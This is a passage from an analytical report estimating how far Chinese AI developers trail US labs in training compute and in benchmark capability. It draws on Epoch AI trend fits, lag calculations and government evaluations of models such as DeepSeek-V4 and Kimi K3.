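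Nesov also thinks that Mythos 5 probably took no more than four times the compute of Opus 4. Given Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4, that would be at most 6 × 10²⁶ operations, about half of Nesov's own figure. The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in July 2026, while the same growth from GPT-5 would give only 3.3 × 10²⁶ in August 2026. Nesov's estimate is therefore plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

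The table probably omits most of the large US training runs. It lists only four models above 10²⁶ operations, all from the US. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

### Which runs to compare

The US-to-Chinese compute ratio ranges from one to several hundred, depending on which models are compared. The next table shows the ratios of three of the US estimates to four of the Chinese ones.

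| Chinese run | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 120 | 310 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 50 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 3–5 | 20–40 | 50–100 |
| Doubao-pro | 3 | 20 | 50 |

Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a seventh of the compute used for GPT-5 and about a fiftieth of that used for Grok 4, even though OpenAI and SpaceXAI released those two models only a month apart. But gpt-oss-120b, a small model that OpenAI released openly in August 2025, took an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly as many as the Chinese model Qwen3-235B.

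Part of the variation comes from comparing models released at different times. V4-Pro came out ten months after GPT-5, and US labs trained larger models in that time. Even among models released close together, the ratios vary widely. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 followed in February. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about eight times as much training compute as R1, and Grok 3 almost 90 times as much.

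R1 is also often compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI's "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times the figure for R1. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute in post-training. If GPT-4o took as much compute as Nesov believes, the ratio would be about 50.

Uncertainty in the estimates matters as much as the choice of models to compare. If the estimate for V4-Pro counts as "confident" and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio of GPT-5's compute to V4-Pro's runs from 0.2 to 250. The upper end is unlikely, since it would require GPT-5 to have taken more compute than Nesov estimates for the largest models of 2026. But the interval includes ratios below 1, so the estimates alone cannot prove that GPT-5 took more compute than V4-Pro. The evidence for a gap is much stronger for Grok 3 and R1,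 where the interval runs from about 7 to 1,100, so Grok 3 almost certainly took several times as much compute as R1.

The natural way to compare the size of training run each country can carry out is to take the largest run on each side at about the same time. Excluding GLM-4-Plus, the largest runs in mid-2025 were Grok 4 and Doubao-pro, and Grok 4 used 20 times as much compute. In mid-2026, the ratio between Mythos 5 and K3 is 50 to 100, but it could be anywhere from 13 to 200 given the lower and higher figures that the growth trend suggests for the US run.

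Choosing models by ability gives a better comparison of the compute that went into each country's best model. Late in 2025, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and an updated Qwen3-235B all scored about 145 on the ECI, Epoch AI's scale of ability, and GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-5 took an estimated four times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max, 14 times as much as Qwen3-235B and 16 times as much as K2 Thinking. GPT-5 is used here because it was the strongest US model with a compute estimate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher, but Epoch AI has no compute estimate for either, and they may have taken much more compute than GPT-5 or somewhat less.

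### Why the largest run is not always the best model

Grok 3 took about ten times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in the same month, but scored lower on the ECI (138.7 against 141.6). R1 scored 139.3 with about one-ninetieth of Grok 3's compute. Grok 4 scored 147.4, while GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150 with an estimated one-eighth of Grok 4's compute. Some of these differences are within the index's margin of error, but the larger run had no clear advantage in any of these cases.

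Differences in method are one explanation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, SpaceXAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a lab should use smaller experiments to get its algorithms right before committing compute to a large run. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and guesses the same was true of Doubao-pro.

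Labs also divide the same compute differently between model size and training data. For any amount of compute, some balance of the two produces the most capable model, but a lab may train a smaller model on more data because it is cheaper and faster to run. The memory of the available chips can force that choice. By Nesov's calculations, the best use of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would have been a model with about 4.2 trillion total parameters, but the servers of the time could run only about 1.3 trillion at an acceptable speed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that Grok 4 and especially GPT-5 were smaller than the best size for the compute then available. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that GPT-5 has between 300 and 900 billion parameters because OpenAI wanted it to run on ordinary eight-chip Nvidia servers.

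Post-training can matter more than the size of the training run. The same commenter thinks that GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 disappointed some users because they had too little reinforcement learning for their amount of pre-training. Two Chinese models improved through post-training with no change in their estimated compute. The first Qwen3-235B, released in April 2025, scored 139.4 on the ECI, and the reasoning version that Alibaba released in July scored 145.3. Epoch AI estimates that both versions used 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. R1 gained more than two points between January and May 2025. Either the extra training used little compute or the estimates do not capture it.

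Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about three times as much compute as its Qwen3-235B and has almost the same score on the index. But Epoch AI's data list the tested version of Qwen3-Max as the "Instruct" model, while the Qwen3-235B score is for the version trained to reason at length. The Qwen3-Max score is also very uncertain, with an interval from 140 to 153. The extra compute may have produced a better base model even though the scores don't show it.

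Training methods also improve, so a newer model can beat an older one with less compute. Training V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, while V3.2 took at least 3.5 × 10²⁴, including the pre-training it inherited. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4*, the V4-Flash base model beat the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks.

Compute is a better guide to ability when other conditions are similar. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro at the same time as V4-Flash, with much the same methods and nearly the same amount of data, but with about four times the compute. The base version of V4-Pro performed better than V4-Flash and improved on DeepSeek's earlier models in reasoning, programming, long texts and general knowledge. Kimi K3 probably took more compute than any earlier open Chinese model in the table. It also beat every other open model in independent tests of intelligence, programming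 and agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

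## The compute lag in months and years

The compute ratio depends heavily on which two runs are compared. Trends fitted to many runs on each side are much less sensitive to that choice, and they also give the growth rates needed to convert a ratio into a lag. Epoch AI fitted such trends in January 2025 and found that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since October 2021, while that of the largest models from elsewhere had grown 4.8-fold a year. At their own growth rate, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level that others had already reached.

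### How Epoch AI fitted the trends

The analysis started from a snapshot of 2,361 models in Epoch AI's full database. Epoch AI did not use its shorter list of notable models because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable. After it dropped models with no date or compute estimate, 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others remained. A model counted as Chinese if at least one of the organisations that developed it had its headquarters in China, so the Chinese group included joint projects with foreign partners.

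The other group is the rest of the world, but at the frontier that is mostly the United States. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of notable models by country and finds that the US and China now account for nearly all of it.

Epoch AI then kept each model that ranked, at its release, among the ten largest its side had trained so far. It next removed everything except language and multimodal models released since 2018. Because the ranking came first, language models had to compete with every other kind of AI system for a place in the top ten, and most from before 2020 were too small to get in. Epoch AI also left out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as outliers, and excluded fine-tuned versions of existing models, which would have counted the same compute twice. This left the 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

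The fit is a log-linear regression of each model's compute on its release date. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI also allowed each line to change slope once, with or without a sudden jump there. It tried the break at every month that left at least ten models in each segment, and compared the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters.

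A single straight line was enough to fit the trend in training compute for models from outside China, but the trend for Chinese models changed slope in October 2021, a year before the first export controls.

The 4.8-fold figure agrees with Epoch AI's other work. In May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of four- to fivefold a year, with similar rates for notable models, the ten largest models and large language models. Its more recent estimate is fivefold, with a 90% interval of four to six. The Chinese rate has less support because it depends on fewer models and on where the fitted trend changes slope.

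### How much the result depends on the method

Epoch AI reported how the growth rates changed under other reasonable choices. The last column of the table is one rate divided by the other, which gives the growth rate of the compute ratio.

| Version | China, growth per year | Elsewhere, growth per year | Time for China to reach the others' level | Growth of the ratio per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
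| Main result | 2.9× | 4.8× | 2 years | 1.66× |
| Only models that set a record for their side | 3.1× | 4.2× | Not reported | 1.35× |
| Best BIC score | 3.5× | 4.3× | 1.5 years | 1.23× |

Chinese training compute grows more slowly than US compute in every version. Over five years, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would multiply by about 12 at the fastest rate of widening, 1.66-fold a year, and would not quite triple at the slowest, 1.23-fold a year.

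In the version with the best BIC score, Chinese compute jumps upwards in April 2021 and then grows 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI chose a different version because of its rule for close scores. If two versions scored within two points of each other, it preferred the one that better predicted data left out of the fit, and if those predictions were also about equally good, it took the simpler one. The two versions must therefore have had nearly the same score, so the data are compatible with Chinese compute growing 2.9-fold or 3.5-fold a year, and with a break in either April or October 2021.

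The result also depends slightly on the minimum of ten models per segment, which Epoch AI calls somewhat arbitrary. Lowering the minimum to five adds a break in late 2019 to the line for models outside China and reduces its later growth rate from 4.8 to 4.4.

### Missing models

Chinese models are harder for Epoch AI to find because the evidence is often in Chinese-language sources. Its staff made a special effort to find them and believe that few frontier models are missing. That is plausible for 2025, when Chinese labs had good commercial reasons to publicise a very large training run.

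If Epoch AI missed large Chinese models mainly in the later years, the estimated Chinese growth rate of 2.9 is too low, and the estimates of the current lag and its future growth are too high. If it missed them mainly in the earlier years, the estimated growth rate is too high.

Since then the problem has shifted towards US models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes that the database is only as complete as what companies and researchers make public, and the leading US labs disclose little. A trend fitted only to known runs would now tend to understate US growth and therefore the lag.

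### From a ratio to a lag

Compute that grows by a factor *g* each year grows by *g*ᵗ in *t* years. It therefore covers a compute ratio of *R* when *g*ᵗ = *R*, and taking logarithms gives the lag:

lag in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

The forward-looking lag uses the follower's yearly growth for *g*, and the backward-looking lag uses the leader's.

Epoch AI's two-year lag is forward-looking: it is the time leading Chinese models would take to reach the frontier's January 2025 training compute. With Chinese compute growing 2.9-fold a year, this lag implies that frontier models used 2.9², or about 8.4, times as much compute as Chinese models in January 2025. The backward-looking lag is the time since frontier models used as much compute as Chinese models did in January 2025. With compute outside China growing 4.8-fold a year, the same ratio gives a backward-looking lag of ln(8.4) / ln(4.8), or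 about 1.4 years.

So "two years behind" and "16 months behind" describe the same finding, but the choice between them matters when comparing compute with capability. People who talk about "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking one, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a newsletter post that measures the gap in ability. Comparing Epoch AI's two years with a backward-looking capability lag overstates the difference between the compute and capability lags by eight months.

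The backward-looking lag is also less sensitive to the choice of trend. In the version with 3.5-fold Chinese growth, a forward-looking lag of 1.5 years implies a ratio of about 6.5 and a backward-looking lag of 14 or 15 months, depending on the growth rate used for the rest of the world. Switching to this version therefore shortens the forward-looking lag by six months but the backward-looking lag by only one or two. Uncertainty about the leader's growth matters somewhat more. For a ratio of 8.4, the backward-looking lag is 18 months if the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and 14 months if it grows sixfold.

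The next table converts some other ratios at the rates in Epoch AI's main result.

| Compute ratio | Backward-looking lag (leader grows 4.8×) | Forward-looking lag (follower grows 2.9×) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8.4 | 16 months | 24 months |
| 22 | 24 months | 35 months |
| 50 | 30 months | 44 months |
| 100 | 35 months | 52 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large differences in the ratio become modest differences in time. Doubling the ratio from 50 to 100 adds only five months to the backward-looking lag. This limits the effect of the large uncertainty about US models' compute, but it can also make a large gap look small, since a country 35 months behind in training compute has runs a hundredth of the size of the leader's.

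At Epoch AI's rates, training compute grows more slowly for Chinese developers than for others, so the ratio grows every year and the backward-looking lag lengthens by about four months a year. The lag would reach two years in January 2027, when Chinese developers would reach the level that others had reached in January 2025.

### Did the trends hold?

If both trends had continued, the ratio would have risen from 8.4 in January 2025 to about 22 by December 2026. In the version with the best BIC score, it would have risen only from 6.5 to about 10. The forecast is now nearly two years old and can be compared with later runs.

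The comparison needs a starting level as well as growth rates. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B were three of the largest models from outside China at the time. Their estimated training compute ranges from 2.1 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a geometric mean of about 3.1 × 10²⁵. A ratio of 8.4 would put the Chinese level at about 3.7 × 10²⁴, close to the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are rough substitutes for the fitted lines, but they are consistent with each other.

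From that starting point, growth of 2.9-fold a year would have brought the Chinese level to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations by July 2026. This figure is in the middle of the estimated range for Kimi K3, released that month, and nearly twice the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ByteDance's Doubao-pro had passed that level by mid-2025. The forecast for China therefore looks about right, or slightly too high. Growth at individual labs was much less regular. DeepSeek's training compute only doubled each year between V3 and V4-Pro, while Moonshot's grew three- to sixfold in the eight months between Kimi K2 Thinking and K3.

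At 4.8-fold growth a year, the level outside China would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁶ by July 2026. Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5 is four times that, and the lower figure that Nesov's other remarks suggest is nearly twice as high. Some excess is expected, because a country's largest run normally lies above a line fitted to its top ten. But Nesov's estimate is too uncertain to be more than weak evidence that the trend held.

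Training compute did not rise steadily to that level either. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI (2025) expected it to use more again for GPT-6.

Spending offers another check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Each dollar buys more computation as chips improve, so the labs' compute has probably grown faster than their spending. But these budgets also pay for research and serving customers, so they could grow quickly even if the largest training run did not.

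US labs will probably find it hard to sustain 4.8-fold annual growth because the supply of chips is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A US lab can increase the compute of its largest training run faster than that only by getting a bigger share of the world's chips, devoting a bigger share of its own chips to one run, training for longer or using the chips more efficiently. If US growth slowed to fourfold a year and Chinese growth stayed at 2.9-fold, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would grow by 38% a year instead of 66%. If US growth slowed to threefold, the ratio would grow by about 3% a year.

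The compute ratio between the largest known US and Chinese runs seems to have grown faster than forecast. In mid-2025, Grok 4 had used about 20 times as much compute as Doubao-pro, against a forecast of 11. A year later, Mythos 5 had used an estimated 50 to 100 times as much as Kimi K3, against a forecast of 18. That would be growth of at least about 2.5-fold in one year, compared with the predicted 1.66-fold. But the plausible range for the second ratio is 13 to 200, so the ratio may not have grown at all. A single undisclosed ByteDance model could also bring it back to the forecast.

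In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gap in training compute "has grown, though not dramatically so". By then the main forecast implied that the ratio had nearly doubled since January 2025, to about 16, while the version with the best BIC score implied growth of only about 30%. Epoch AI's wording could describe either. It had less data on total compute budgets and guessed, with little confidence, that the gap in those had not changed much.

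The evidence therefore supports the forecast's direction more strongly than its magnitude. Chinese runs have grown at roughly the predicted rate, and US runs have probably grown faster, but the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 10 from one of 22 or more.

### Dating the lag from individual runs

Analysts can also measure a compute lag without fitting a trend, by comparing the dates of two training runs of the same size. scaling01, writing about ability, notes that labs release models months apart and a follower's model seldom matches one of the leader's exactly, so the analyst has to use the leader's next model above or below it. One choice overstates the lag and the other understates it. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is widening, but the result depends on the type of curve chosen, and the fit can hide a recent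 break in the trend.

The direct method gives longer compute lags than Epoch AI's trends. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The first Chinese model firmly estimated to have used as much training compute is ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which was out by mid-2025, so the lag was at most about 27 months. The trends imply about 18 months for the same date. If the doubtful estimate for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus is right, a Chinese lab reached GPT-4's compute sooner and the two methods agree more closely.

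The next milestone is 10²⁶ operations, which Grok 3 passed in February 2025. No known Chinese run has reached it. Kimi K3, released 17 months after Grok 3, probably used between an eighth and a quarter of that amount. If the training compute of the largest Chinese runs grew 2.9-fold a year from K3's level, it would reach 10²⁶ operations between late 2027 and mid-2028, 33 to 40 months after Grok 3.

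The direct lags are longer partly because GPT-4 and Grok 3 were unusually large for their time. A lag measured from such a run is the time China took to match the US lab using the most compute, while Epoch AI's trends compare typical members of each side's top ten. Grok 3 used so much more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a Chinese lab could match Anthropic's compute long before it matched SpaceXAI's.

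Both methods rely on release dates, although the compute was used earlier. According to scaling01, citing the model's system card, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at US labs could add about a month to the gap. If so, lags calculated from release dates are about a month too short. This error is small compared with the others, but it could grow if US labs hold back their largest models for longer.

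## The capability lag

Unlike compute, ability has no natural unit, so to measure the capability lag analysts first have to put models evaluated on different tests on one scale. The estimated lag depends heavily on which scale they choose. For one Chinese model released in July 2026, published estimates range from a few weeks to six months.

### Putting models on one scale

Researchers measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or bugs to fix in a program. No benchmark stays useful for long, because early models fail nearly every task and later ones solve nearly all of them, and in both cases the scores barely distinguish a good model from a better one. Averaging many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because labs seldom test their models on the same ones.

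Item response theory, a method developed for exams, estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. A question that strong students miss must be hard, and a student who answers hard questions must be strong. An examiner can even compare students who sat different papers, as long as the papers share some questions or some students sat both. In the simplest version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

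probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated ability has risen linearly over time, although the fit uses no data on dates or compute. Steady growth helps in measuring a lag because a given gap in points always corresponds to the same number of months.

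Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a scale with arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a person would need.

### Seven months on average

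The average lag of seven months that Epoch AI reports, with its range of four to 14, comes from this scale.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a typical case. It came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, had passed that level on 16 April with scores of 146.8 and 144.9, so DeepSeek was seven and a half months behind.

But the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had already reached V3.2's level in July, scoring 145.3 just over three months after o3 and o4-mini. That gap is slightly shorter than Epoch AI's minimum of four months, perhaps because scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI refits the index. No Chinese model in the data did noticeably better during the rest of the year, while the US frontier rose from 147 with Grok 4 in July to 154 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. The backward-looking lag therefore more than doubled between July and December. This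 lag drops when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows every day until the next one, so estimates made in the week of a release show it at its shortest.

The scores are also imprecise. V3.2's confidence interval runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The lower end matches OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and the upper end is just below Grok 4, from July. On that evidence alone, DeepSeek's lag could have been from about five months to ten or more.

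### DeepSeek-V4 and the US government's tests

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. It says the Pro model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, DeepSeek concludes that it trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, wrote that the gap felt larger.

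The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, put the lag at about eight months. In its evaluation, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, including two held-out benchmarks whose tasks developers could not have trained on. CAISI used item response theory to combine the results into one score. Each 200-point increase in that score triples a model's odds of solving a task.

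| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
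| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined score | All | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

The 460-point gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. CAISI found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

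Nearly all of the disagreement with DeepSeek comes from the first three benchmarks in the table, where V4-Pro trails Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model about two months older, by 14 to 17 points. On the other six, V4-Pro scores higher on four and lower on two, and the difference is never more than five points. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so the first three benchmarks carry half the weight in V4-Pro's score. Based on the other six alone, the lag would be about two months, which is also what CAISI infers from the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

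The three tests deserve this much weight. The mathematics benchmarks do little to separate the four models, which all score at least 90% on them. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

Private tests are open to criticism too. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks in PortBench, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it. CAISI also has an interest in the results, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that the department promised to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI" when it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models. But CAISI's result is close to the seven-month average from Epoch AI, a private organisation that used mostly different tests. Chris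 McGuire, a supporter of tighter controls, also treats DeepSeek's own figures as broadly consistent with a seven-month lead in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

CAISI (2025) had found a similar pattern half a year earlier when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model nearly equalled GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%) and beat it on one of two mathematics tests. But on Cybench, a set of multi-step hacking tasks, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

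### The dispute over Kimi K3

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, several commentators concluded that the lag had nearly disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates of a six-to-12-month lag. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, put the gap at a matter of weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

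Others saw a smaller change. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested that the gap had shrunk from six to nine months to three to five. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, thought the gap was at least four months and probably about six. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, found K3 as good at agentic coding as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. That would put K3 three and a half to six and a half months behind.

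The newsletter writer scaling01 calculated the lag on two scales, the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and the ECI. Epoch AI had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, from early results published by Epoch AI and Moonshot.

| Scale | Lag from the nearest US models | Lag from fitted trends |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
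| Preliminary ECI estimate | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Both trend figures are longer than the direct ones because K3 was above the Chinese trend, and the direct method counts that lead in full. scaling01 doubted that one model was enough to show a break in the trend. The ECI figures could easily change. On Epoch AI's December scores, the lower end of K3's interval falls just below Gemini 3 Pro, which was eight months old when K3 appeared.

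The forward-looking lag is longer. On the ECI trend, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview (estimated score 161) in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch and nearly eight months after K3's. If Moonshot keeps up its own faster pace, it would get there in late December 2026. Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis trend, but never on the ECI trend.

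### Why the choice of benchmarks matters

K3's abilities are uneven, so its rank depends on what a test covers. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a ranking based on people's votes for the front-end code (the code for the visible part of a website) whose results they prefer. It scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some US models solved close to 90%.

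An index combines such results into one number by weighting them. By scaling01's count, tests of agents and short programming jobs make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Scaling01 considers that index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. The ECI includes FrontierMath and gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish well between models. It also leaves out rankings based on votes, because it requires scores between 0 and 1, so K3's best result doesn't count.

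The benchmarks Moonshot chose were even more favourable to K3. Moonshot published results on 35, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmarks in the set and none on hacking, biology or very long texts.

Hacking is the only area in which governments have published tests of K3. In late July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less capable than the leading US models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The assessment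 does not estimate the lag in months, and K3's overall score has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark.

Benchmark scores also usually leave out cost. Ball called K3 "very token hungry", and it cost $0.94 a task on the Artificial Analysis tests, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. A lab with few chips may match a rival's score but be unable to serve as many customers.

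### Measurements from autumn 2026

The more recent figures are as inconsistent as those for K3. In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a small model. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a programming benchmark, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0% (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was about two months old when V4.1-Flash was released.

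Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, tracks the performance gap as a percentage. It fell from 9% in May to a record low of 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and to about 3% after V4.1-Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was still 9% or more. Converting either percentage into a time lag requires knowing how quickly scores on that test rise. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, also quotes an estimate of two to three months from Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

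Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on 4 December, gives a lag of 93 days on a new scale called the Progress Index. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 points, 11 or 12 behind the leading closed models. These results are compatible because the lag is the time K3.1 Pro took to reach an earlier US model's level, while the point gap compares it with the best models now available. A large point gap after a short lag suggests that the US frontier moved quickly in the meantime.

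Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. None of the autumn measurements yet shows a lag that long. But the measurements showing the shortest lags come from developers' own tests or from scales without a long track record, and none is as broad as CAISI's evaluation of V4.

### Unreleased models

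All these estimates depend on models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, chief AI scientist at Z.ai, said in January 2026 that the gap "may in fact be widening" because US companies have many unreleased models (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). Tang presumably had no inside knowledge of those models, but a Chinese developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate the US lead.

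An unreleased US model changes the backward-looking lag only if it reached the Chinese model's level before any released model did. Mythos Preview does not change K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 is well below it and other US models had passed K3's level earlier. But unreleased models can greatly lengthen the forward-looking lag, because they raise the level Chinese labs have to reach.

Release delays will affect the backward-looking lag once a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview. The lag will depend on whether analysts count from Mythos Preview's internal use at Anthropic in February 2026, its launch in April, or the June release of Fable 5, which scores almost as high. The first and last dates are three and a half months apart. The choice of date also matters for older models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it the following April. If the announced version was as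 good as the released one, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 11 months behind rather than seven and a half.

Chinese labs also finish their models some time before release, so release dates understate the lag only by the difference between the two countries' delays. scaling01 suspected in July that this difference had grown, because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models while the rules for releasing them were unclear. If so, some of K3's apparent catch-up came from a pause in US releases. K3.1 Pro's deficit of 11 or 12 points in December is consistent with this explanation, but also with faster US progress since July.

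### Models tuned to benchmarks

Developers can also train a model to do well on particular tests, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading US ones are not, so the measured gap may be smaller than the real one. Mowshowitz thinks K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice.

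DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, but only 44% on the held-out PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, had a similar gap, scoring 73% and 41%, so these scores are no evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public benchmark more than OpenAI did. PortBench may simply be harder and better at separating strong models from weaker ones, though one comparison can't rule out that one or both companies tuned their models.

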